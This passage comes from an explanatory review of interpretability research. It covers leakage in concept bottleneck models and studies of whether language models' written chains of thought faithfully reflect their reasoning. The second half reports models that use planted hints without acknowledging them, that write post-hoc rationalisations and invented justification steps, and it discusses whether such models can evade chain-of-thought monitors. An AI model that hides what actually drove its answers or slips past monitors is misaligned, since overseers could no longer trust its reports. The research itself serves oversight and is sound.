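Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other identified 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wings are black. They compared three training schemes:

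- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts, while *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, which people have labelled. The two parts first work together when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ gives priority to the answer.

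| Model | X-rays: root mean square error in the grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on x-rays, where the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On birds it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. But when the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched the ones in training, the joint model got 48.2% wrong and the standard network got 62.7% wrong.

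The design also lets people run tests that they can't run with a probe. For example, a radiologist can delete the bone spur from the list of concepts and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for building models this way. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she argues that an explanation added afterwards must differ from the model somewhere, since a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. But she draws the harsher conclusion that if one explanation in ten is wrong, users can't trust any of them, because they can't tell which one is wrong.

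An explanation can match every one of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation based only on race could match most of the predictions even though the model never used race. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because it provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.

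Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She gives the example of a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results led the team to correct errors in the data.

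Rudin's argument is strong for tables of data whose columns already have meanings. A person's age is in the input, so a rule that mentions age refers to something anyone can check. In a bottleneck model for photographs, a black-box neural network has to compute "red wings" from pixels. The argument covers *f*, which reads the named values, but whether the names are accurate depends on *g*, the network that computes those values.

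### How extra information gets through

A bottleneck model can sometimes tell two species of bird apart even if both have red wings and match on every other concept in the list. For example, *g* might give "wing colour: red" a value of 0.62 for the first species and 0.68 for the second. If *f* computes the probability of the second species as σ(100 × (*c* − 0.65)), where *c* is the value for red wings, the result is 5% at 0.62 and 95% at 0.68, so the model is nearly always right. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the species has passed through a variable named for something else.

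The training objective favours encoding the species in the concept values. Suppose *g* would otherwise give 0.68 to both species. Lowering the value to 0.62 for one of them raises the average concept error by 0.046 on the logarithmic scale that training normally uses, but reduces the species error from 0.693, equivalent to a coin toss, to 0.049. Joint training therefore favours the change unless λ is above about 14. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds. A smaller gap between the values would raise the concept error even less, and a steeper *f* could still distinguish the species.

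This model's variable for red wings has an accurate readout and affects the answer, which changes when the variable moves from 0.62 to 0.68. Only its label is wrong. Both species have red wings, so someone correcting the value by hand would set it to 1. At 1 the model always chooses the second species, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

### The experiments of 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck. They trained x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts each and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they achieved with all ten. With joint training, a single variable labeled "bone spurs"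 could evidently carry nearly all the network's information about the knee. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to the predictor's.

That result suggested that *g* leaks because joint training trains it to help predict the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also happens when *g* is trained only to recognise the concepts. They trained *g* to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained *f* to tell odd digits from even ones using *g*'s confidence values. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A predictor that used those true values could only guess, but the model was right 69% of the time.

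A confidence value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the value carries information about shape even among images that aren't 4s. *f* can use this information even though *g* wasn't trained on the task.

A model can also perform well with meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues made random cuts through the space of pixel values and used the side of each cut on which an image fell as a concept. A model given confidence values for 100 such concepts told odd numbers from even ones 92% of the time, not far below the 99% of a network given the pixels. Good performance with a set of concepts is therefore poor evidence that those concepts matter to the task.

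Another of their experiments left out a concept that the model needed. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Knowing only those two signs allows at most 75% accuracy, because they agree and determine the answer half the time, and otherwise the third sign decides it. Joint models were right more than 90% of the time for suitable values of λ, and each of the two named values contained information about the third sign. Adding a spare, unlabelled value for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the model didn't reliably encode the concept there.

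Margeloiu and colleagues also found that the "wing pattern" concept seemed to depend on the whole bird, not just its wings, even in independently trained models. Their evidence came from saliency maps, which they concede may be poorly suited to this purpose. The result is still plausible, because Koh and colleagues had cleaned the bird data by giving every bird of a species the same concept labels, so *g* could learn to predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from its beak. A better test would be to edit the wings in a photograph and check whether the concept's value changes.

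### Yes-or-no concepts and separate training

Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the digits through which extra information leaks. In the example with red wings, *f* would receive 1 for both species and could not distinguish them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found the same effect in data where the concepts were unrelated to the answer. Models that received confidence values still scored well, but accuracy fell to about 50% with yes-or-no values.

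Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss in accuracy on the bird photographs. "Soft" models pass on a confidence value for each concept, while "hard" ones pass on only yes or no.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
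| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model with λ = 0.01 almost never got every concept right, yet it named the species about as well as any other. Someone reading its display would see errors on nearly every bird and could not tell how the model reached the right answer.

The hard model was less accurate partly because it predicted each concept separately, so it could predict both fur and scales for the same animal. Havasi and colleagues made each prediction depend on the earlier ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The improved model took about five times as long to train as a soft one.

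Some information still leaks through yes-or-no values. In the experiment with random cuts, 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts allowed 78% accuracy, because enough crude facts about an image can together identify the digit.

In independent training, *f* learns only from true values, so it cannot learn that 0.62 and 0.68 mean different species. Margeloiu and colleagues thought this might be the only scheme that achieves the design's goals. On birds, its error rate was 4 points higher than that of joint training. Sequential training had the same increase in error but lacks this protection, because *f* learns from *g*'s confidence values, as it did in the experiment with the missing 4s and 5s.

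### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects the model's concepts one at a time. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting all ten helped independently trained models the most. But a joint model with λ set too low became slightly worse when given the correct concept values, as we would expect from the red-wing example. Havasi and colleagues also found that, on birds, the accuracy of soft joint models dropped quickly as more concepts were corrected, while the accuracy of hard models rose.

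A correction can fail for reasons other than leakage. The bird models took scores without fixed limits as inputs, so no number obviously meant "yes", and Koh and colleagues substituted a value near the top of the range seen in training. When they trained a joint model on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Successful corrections can also make a model look better than it is. All birds of a species share the same labels, so an expert who supplies the "true" concepts describes the species to the model, perhaps including features that this particular bird lacks. Koh and colleagues corrected only concepts visible in the photograph, and they still call the results optimistic.

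### Side channels

Leakage often supplies information that the list of concepts omits. A designer can instead send that information through a side channel, which runs from the input to the answer without passing through the named concepts.

Suppose there are four equally common species, two with red wings and two with blue, and wing colour is the only named concept. Choosing among four species takes 2 bits of information, and wing colour supplies 1. A hard model with no side channel is right half the time. If a side channel supplies the other bit, the model can always be right. The display then shows only half of what determines the answer, so the designer has given up coverage for accuracy. This is often better than leakage, because "red" can still mean red and the user knows that something is missing.

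Havasi and colleagues measure the gap with a completeness score,

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

where *I* is the information that the quantities after the semicolon give about the answer *y*. In the example, *C* is 1/2. A score of 1 means that the input contains nothing useful beyond the concepts. Their side channel can also be switched off, in which case a small network fills in its values by guessing them from the named concepts. On both birds and hospital records, models trained with only some of the concepts matched the accuracy of leaky soft models with the channel on, and that of ordinary hard models with it off.

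The score *C* depends on how much a concept could contribute, not on whether the model uses it. If the side channel in the example carried both bits, it could identify all four species, and *f* could ignore wing colour, but *C* would still be 1/2. Koh and colleagues had raised the concern that a side channel may duplicate the concept a person is trying to change. Only correcting the concept by hand would reveal that the model was ignoring it. Havasi and colleagues ran that test, and corrections worked as well with a side channel as without one, except on birds when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

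Other designs do have the problem. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note that an unrestricted side channel improves performance but brings leakage back, and they propose three ways to reduce it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains the side channel against an opponent so that the channel carries no information about the named concepts.

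### Measuring leakage

Leakage doesn't harm a model's accuracy, so ordinary testing won't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". To detect leakage, the paper ranks the concepts from least to most relevant to the answer. It then checks, for larger and larger groups of concepts, whether the model's values predict the answer better than the true values do. The leakage score is zero if they never do.

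Other measures compare amounts of information directly. In the red-wing example, the true value gives no information about which of the two species a bird belongs to, but the model's value gives almost a full bit. The leak is the difference between the two amounts. Measuring it in a real model requires a second program to estimate how much information each value gives. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) that the choice of program affected how stable the result was. They tested their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

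A low leakage score can also mean that the system doesn't use the displayed concepts to produce its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on how much extra information their concepts carried about the answer. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two variants that represent each concept in a richer form scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't need to carry extra information. Leakage scores should therefore be paired with a test of whether the concepts affect the answer. These figures come from a single training run, so the order of the first three may not be reliable.

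### Language models with concept layers

Ten concepts may be enough to assess a knee, but a language model has to be able to write about any subject. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, observes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of language models. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts layers of named concepts into an existing model without adding learned parameters, and reports that the model performs about as well as before.

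Guide Labs, an AI company, trained a model around its concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. To supply the labels, they extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to mark where each one occurs in more than a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer sits just before the output. For each word *y* that the model might produce, it splits the score ℓ into contributions from the concepts and a remainder:

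ℓ(*y*) = Σ φ_c(*y*) + ρ(*y*)

Here φ_c is the contribution of concept *c*, and ρ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "referee" has a score of 6.0, of which 3.5 comes from "football", 1.5 from "rules" and 1.0 from the remainder. Deleting "football" will lower the score by exactly 3.5. The remainder is a side channel, but the display shows its size, so a reader can see how much the concepts leave out.

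Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models' extra training would have put them ahead anyway. For a fairer comparison, the company trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss didn't grow with scale. In larger models, more of each prediction went through the concepts and less through the remainder. All of these figures are the developer's own. If independent researchers confirm them, they will weaken the claim that interpretability has to reduce performance more as models grow.

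Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires that the contributions correctly predict the effect of changing a concept, from semantic faithfulness, which requires that the description of the concept is right and that the concepts cover enough of the prediction. They class leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness. If the value called "sports" also encodes gender, the reported contribution of "sports" to a word is still numerically correct. A person who suppressed "sports" would see the predicted change without learning that some of it was due to gender.

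### What the wiring guarantees

In a strict bottleneck, with no side channel, two inputs that produce the same concept values must produce the same answer. That gives the concept layer a causal role by construction, which no probe has. The guarantee applies only to the layer as a whole, because *f* may give one concept no weight. A designer who wants to display a single concept still has to clamp its value and check whether the answer changes.

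The display also has to show the values as *f* receives them. A screen that prints both 0.62 and 0.68 as "red wings: yes" hides the only difference *f* can use to tell the two species apart, even though the model's bottleneck is complete. If *f* receives only yes or no, the screen shows the same values that *f* uses. Written reasoning can have the same problem, because the bottleneck is text and the choice of words could carry information beyond their meaning.

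Forcing the computation through named variables cannot guarantee that the names are accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that a variable from which a concept can be predicted need not encode only that concept, and that training usually checks only whether the concept can be predicted. Rudin's claim that an interpretable model's explanation is faithful therefore holds for a bottleneck model if "red wings" is treated only as the name of a number that *f* reads. Whether that number represents wing colour depends on what *g* learned, and testing this requires birds whose wing colour and species are paired differently than in training.

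## Is a written chain of thought a faithful display of reasoning?

A chain of thought is both a display for the user and an input to the model. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. When multiplying 23 by 47, for example, it can write "23 × 40 = 920" and "23 × 7 = 161", then use those written results to get 1,081.

A chain of thought always has this double role, whereas an emotion meter has it only if a designer gives it one, as Fu and colleagues did when they put each townsperson's mood paragraph into the prompt. A meter also shows the same quantity at every moment, while a model writes a new chain of thought for each question and may mention all, some or none of the things that influenced its answer.

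Even with this feedback, the model can still read the question when it answers, so the question can affect the answer directly as well as through the text. A model asked for the capital of France might write three sentences about French history and then "Paris", but it would have written "Paris" without them. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish chain of thought as computation, like the multiplication, from chain of thought as rationalisation, like the French history, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. One text can be both, since a model might settle on its answer in the second line and keep writing for another ten. A reader can't tell from the wording where the model settled.

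### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested when a model's conclusion becomes certain as it writes out its reasoning. They had a model with 175 billion parameters answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing 100 chains of thought for each question. Most chains were three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each chain off after every sentence, starting with no text at all, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four didn't change the answer. They call reasoning post hoc if the model writes it when the conclusion is already certain.

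In another test, the researchers replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was still an option and was slightly closer to 6%. The edit led the model away from an answer it could have worked out from the question.

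The table shows results for five of the eight sets. The first two columns of figures give, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the share of cuts or mistakes that changed the answer, averaged over their positions in the text.

| Questions | Text cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
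| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning had little effect on the model's answers to easy science questions, but the model needed it for algebra. On logic questions, the text often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so someone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it did nothing.

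Lanham and colleagues also replaced the text with rows of dots, which gave the model as many extra tokens to compute with but no words. Accuracy didn't rise, so the benefit didn't come from the extra computation alone. They then tested label validity by rewording the text. This made little difference to performance, which suggests that the model was using the meaning of the sentences rather than a code hidden in their phrasing.

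Neither cutting the text nor adding mistakes to it is a conclusive test. If a model notices a planted mistake and corrects it, its answer stays the same, and the test counts its reasoning as post hoc even though the model was evidently using the text. Cutting can also fail to detect that a model uses its text, as ablation failed to detect the role of fear in the game character D. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared the two kinds of test on newer reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Removing the final part of the text usually had less effect than inserting a wrong final value, which the models often copied.

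Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they tested. This is probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, the written reasoning on a given task can therefore stop affecting the answer, even though it looks the same on screen.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

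Cutting text from a chain of thought shows whether that text affects the answer, but not whether something else does too. Researchers can test for omissions by planting a known influence and checking whether the text mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which, for example, the answers followed a positional pattern or an authority figure favoured one of them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the models' answers shifted towards the bias and their explanations didn't mention it.

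Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

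Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He gave them 498 questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests this is because his hints were more explicit and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may also have changed since.

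The choice of judge matters a lot. Young also used a two-stage classifier that counted any text containing certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the two-stage classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
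| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The 43-point gap for the professor probably comes from chains of thought that mention him without relying on his view, or at least without stating that they do. If a chain of thought notes the professor's view and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, it contains the keyword, but a judge checking whether the argument depends on the hint may not count it. The ranking of models also changes with the judge, since Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh according to Sonnet and first according to the classifier. A percentage of "faithful" reasoning therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which judge was used and what rule it applied.

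Some of the answers may have switched for reasons other than the hint. Like the experiment that switched agents' emotions, this one needs a baseline. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence would provide one.

Whether a chain of thought omits an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the chain of thought was almost complete.

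Many users never see the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. In 55.4% of cases where a model followed the hint, the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Some providers show a summary of the reasoning instead. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may drop the hesitations and corrections a reader would need and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A summary is therefore a failure of readout accuracy, whether or not the full reasoning reflects the model's computation.

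### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself.

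In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents can't be south of each other in any meaningful sense, and answered "no" again. Each argument sounds reasonable to someone who hasn't read the other. Across 200 attempts at each question, the model answered "no" 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second.

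The researchers collected ten answers to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points, and that leaning would produce the wrong answer to the question it got wrong more often. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs.

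Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards an answer because of how the question is worded and then writes an argument for it. They accept that the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the stated facts changed between the two questions but the style of argument didn't, which fits either explanation. In 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. Probes could also partly predict the leaning before the model had written any reasoning.

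The lowest rates are hard to interpret because, by the researchers' estimate, about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous. An earlier version of the dataset, with more ambiguous questions, produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. A few ambiguous questions could account for both of Claude's unfaithful pairs and perhaps most of DeepSeek-R1's, but the 13.5% rate is much too high to explain this way.

They found another kind of unfaithful text in solutions to hard competition mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every *n* for which an equation has solutions in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. The final answer was correct, but the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified that step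 as clearly invalid.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying one. A visible error is a good reason to doubt the answer, but sound written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model reached its answer that way.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests a wider range of behaviour by changing details of a prompt and observing what the model does. In one example, the model says it chose a television show for its popularity, but the experiments indicate that this explanation is wrong. In other examples, the reasoning contains no false statements but omits something important to the decision. Predictions of the model's behaviour made with interpretability tools were no better than those made from the transcript alone, so the transcript, though imperfect, may still be the best evidence available.

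### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of activations, and no short text could mention everything that mattered. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the texts failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. In a further test, they replaced each text that omitted the hint with three dots. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so some of these texts did affect the answer.

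A hint can affect a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 10% of attempts, and in 60% when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. An experimenter takes the reasoning the model wrote with the hint, removes any mention of the professor, and places the rest after the original question, without the hint. If the model now chooses C in 45% of attempts, the reasoning can account for 35 of the 50 percentage points that the hint added. The hint influenced which arguments the model wrote, and those arguments influenced its answer. Zaman and Srivastava used this kind of method, called causal mediation analysis, and found that part of the hint's effect did pass through reasoning that never mentioned it.

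This correction is useful because it shows that a chain of thought can have a causal role and still fail on coverage. It helps less if a reader wants to know why the model chose C, because the written arguments did contribute to the choice, but the model wouldn't have written them without the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is weaker. They had models write many chains of thought for each question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, that chance was close to 0.9 with 16 chains. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include a mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), and a user normally sees only one chain. They reply that writing more chains hardly helped with some other hints, such as an answer hidden in metadata, so the measure distinguishes hints that models sometimes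 mention from hints that they almost never mention.

### Explanation or early warning?

Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter, partly because they want different things from the text. Barez and colleagues (2025) argue that chain of thought is not explainability. In their survey, about a quarter of recent papers on chain of thought treated it as evidence that a model was interpretable, and the share was higher in fields such as medicine and autonomous systems. They object that coherence isn't evidence of faithfulness, and they want researchers to check the text against the model's internal computation.

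Korbak and colleagues (2025), a large group that included researchers at OpenAI, call the ability to monitor chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They accept that the text can be unfaithful, but think it often reveals unwanted behaviour that a monitor would otherwise miss. They call the opportunity fragile because changes in how developers build and train models could remove it.

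METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative without being fully faithful. According to Young, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI take a similar view, distinguishing the strict requirement that the text mirror the computation from the weaker requirement that it correlate with safety-relevant behaviour.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of a chain of thought. A doctor who asks why a model recommended surgery needs the actual reason, since a plausible substitute could do harm. A monitor for plans to delete a company's backups only has to detect those plans when they exist, so it can work even if the rest of the text is inaccurate.

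The main dispute is whether failures on simple hints predict failures on serious misbehaviour. A model can copy a professor's answer in one step without needing to write about it. A complicated plan may take many steps, which the model may be unable to keep track of without writing. Emmons and colleagues make this point in the title of their 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If this continues to hold, monitoring could work well on complex tasks despite the low figures from hint tests. But monitoring the chain of thought gives no protection against misbehaviour that a model can carry out without writing anything down, and the range of such misbehaviour grows as models improve.

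### Faithfulness and monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The reader is usually another language model but may be a person. Faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the computation, whereas monitorability also depends on the reader's skill.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) measures monitorability by changing the model's input and checking whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains the score, called g-mean². In its simplest form, it is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it passes. A monitor that catches 80% and passes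 90% scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores 0 because it passes none, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

The full version adjusts for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. If a model chooses C in 10% of runs without a hint and 50% with one, the hint accounts for only about 40 of those 50 points, and a monitor shouldn't be penalized for not flagging the remaining answers.

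Li and colleagues tested whether faithfulness and monitorability go together. In their first study, models looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers changed DeepSeek-14B's activations along a direction linked to identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is weak evidence that the written step of identifying a flaw corresponded to something in the computation. A jury of three language models then judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. It was right 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

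The jury labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses by three models as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that wrongly claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The program reserves enough, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A more faithful chain of thought wouldn't have helped this jury, because the false claim was already written out and the jury didn't recognise it as wrong.

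In Li and colleagues' second study, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether an expert's endorsement had changed a model's answer. But the monitor was also given the correct answer, and in this sample every influenced answer was wrong and every uninfluenced one was right. A rule that only checked whether the final answer was correct would also have scored 22 out of 22. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but still count the result as support for using the monitor on similar cases. The result supports comparing the model's answer with the correct one, but does not show whether the chain of thought helped.

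### Do the tests of faithfulness agree?

If the faithfulness tests all measured one property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had each model write several chains of thought per question, scored these on one test, and trained the model on the highest-scoring ones. In some runs, they also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring ones. They then measured the trained model on the other tests.

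Four of the tests came from Lanham and colleagues: cutting the text short, adding a mistake, replacing the text with filler, and rewording it. Training on one of these improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About half would improve by chance if the training had no general effect, so the tests overlap only modestly. Training on added mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores well on rewording if its answer stays the same when the text changes, but scores well on the other three if its answer changes.

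In another test, researchers change the model rather than the text. They train it to forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. Training towards this measure improved the text-based scores more consistently, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The measure might therefore be the better training target, but it suits only a narrow range of tasks. In mathematics, forgetting a step may mean forgetting a number or operator that the model needs everywhere else.

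Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its result depends heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. Young's two classifiers illustrate the problem. A developer who reports that a model's reasoning has become "more faithful" should therefore name the test used, and preferably give results from several tests.

### Training for shorter reasoning

Long chains of thought are expensive, so developers train models to write shorter ones. Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied three ways of doing this: a fixed limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. They measured faithfulness by how much a chain of thought helps other language models predict what the first model will do in a similar case. If *a*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the text and *a*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

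(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

If the text raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors and scores 33%.

The score fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. One method shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But another method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning is not necessarily less informative.

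Most of the loss came from the models' answers rather than their explanations. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with one target length, the reasoning still emphasised glucose, but repeated attempts at the same case agreed only 83.5% of the time, down from 99.4%. The score for these patients fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Even an accurate explanation doesn't let an observer reliably predict an answer that varies between attempts, so a score based on prediction depends on both the quality of the display and the consistency of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg would also object that helping an observer predict behaviour isn't the same as describing the computation.

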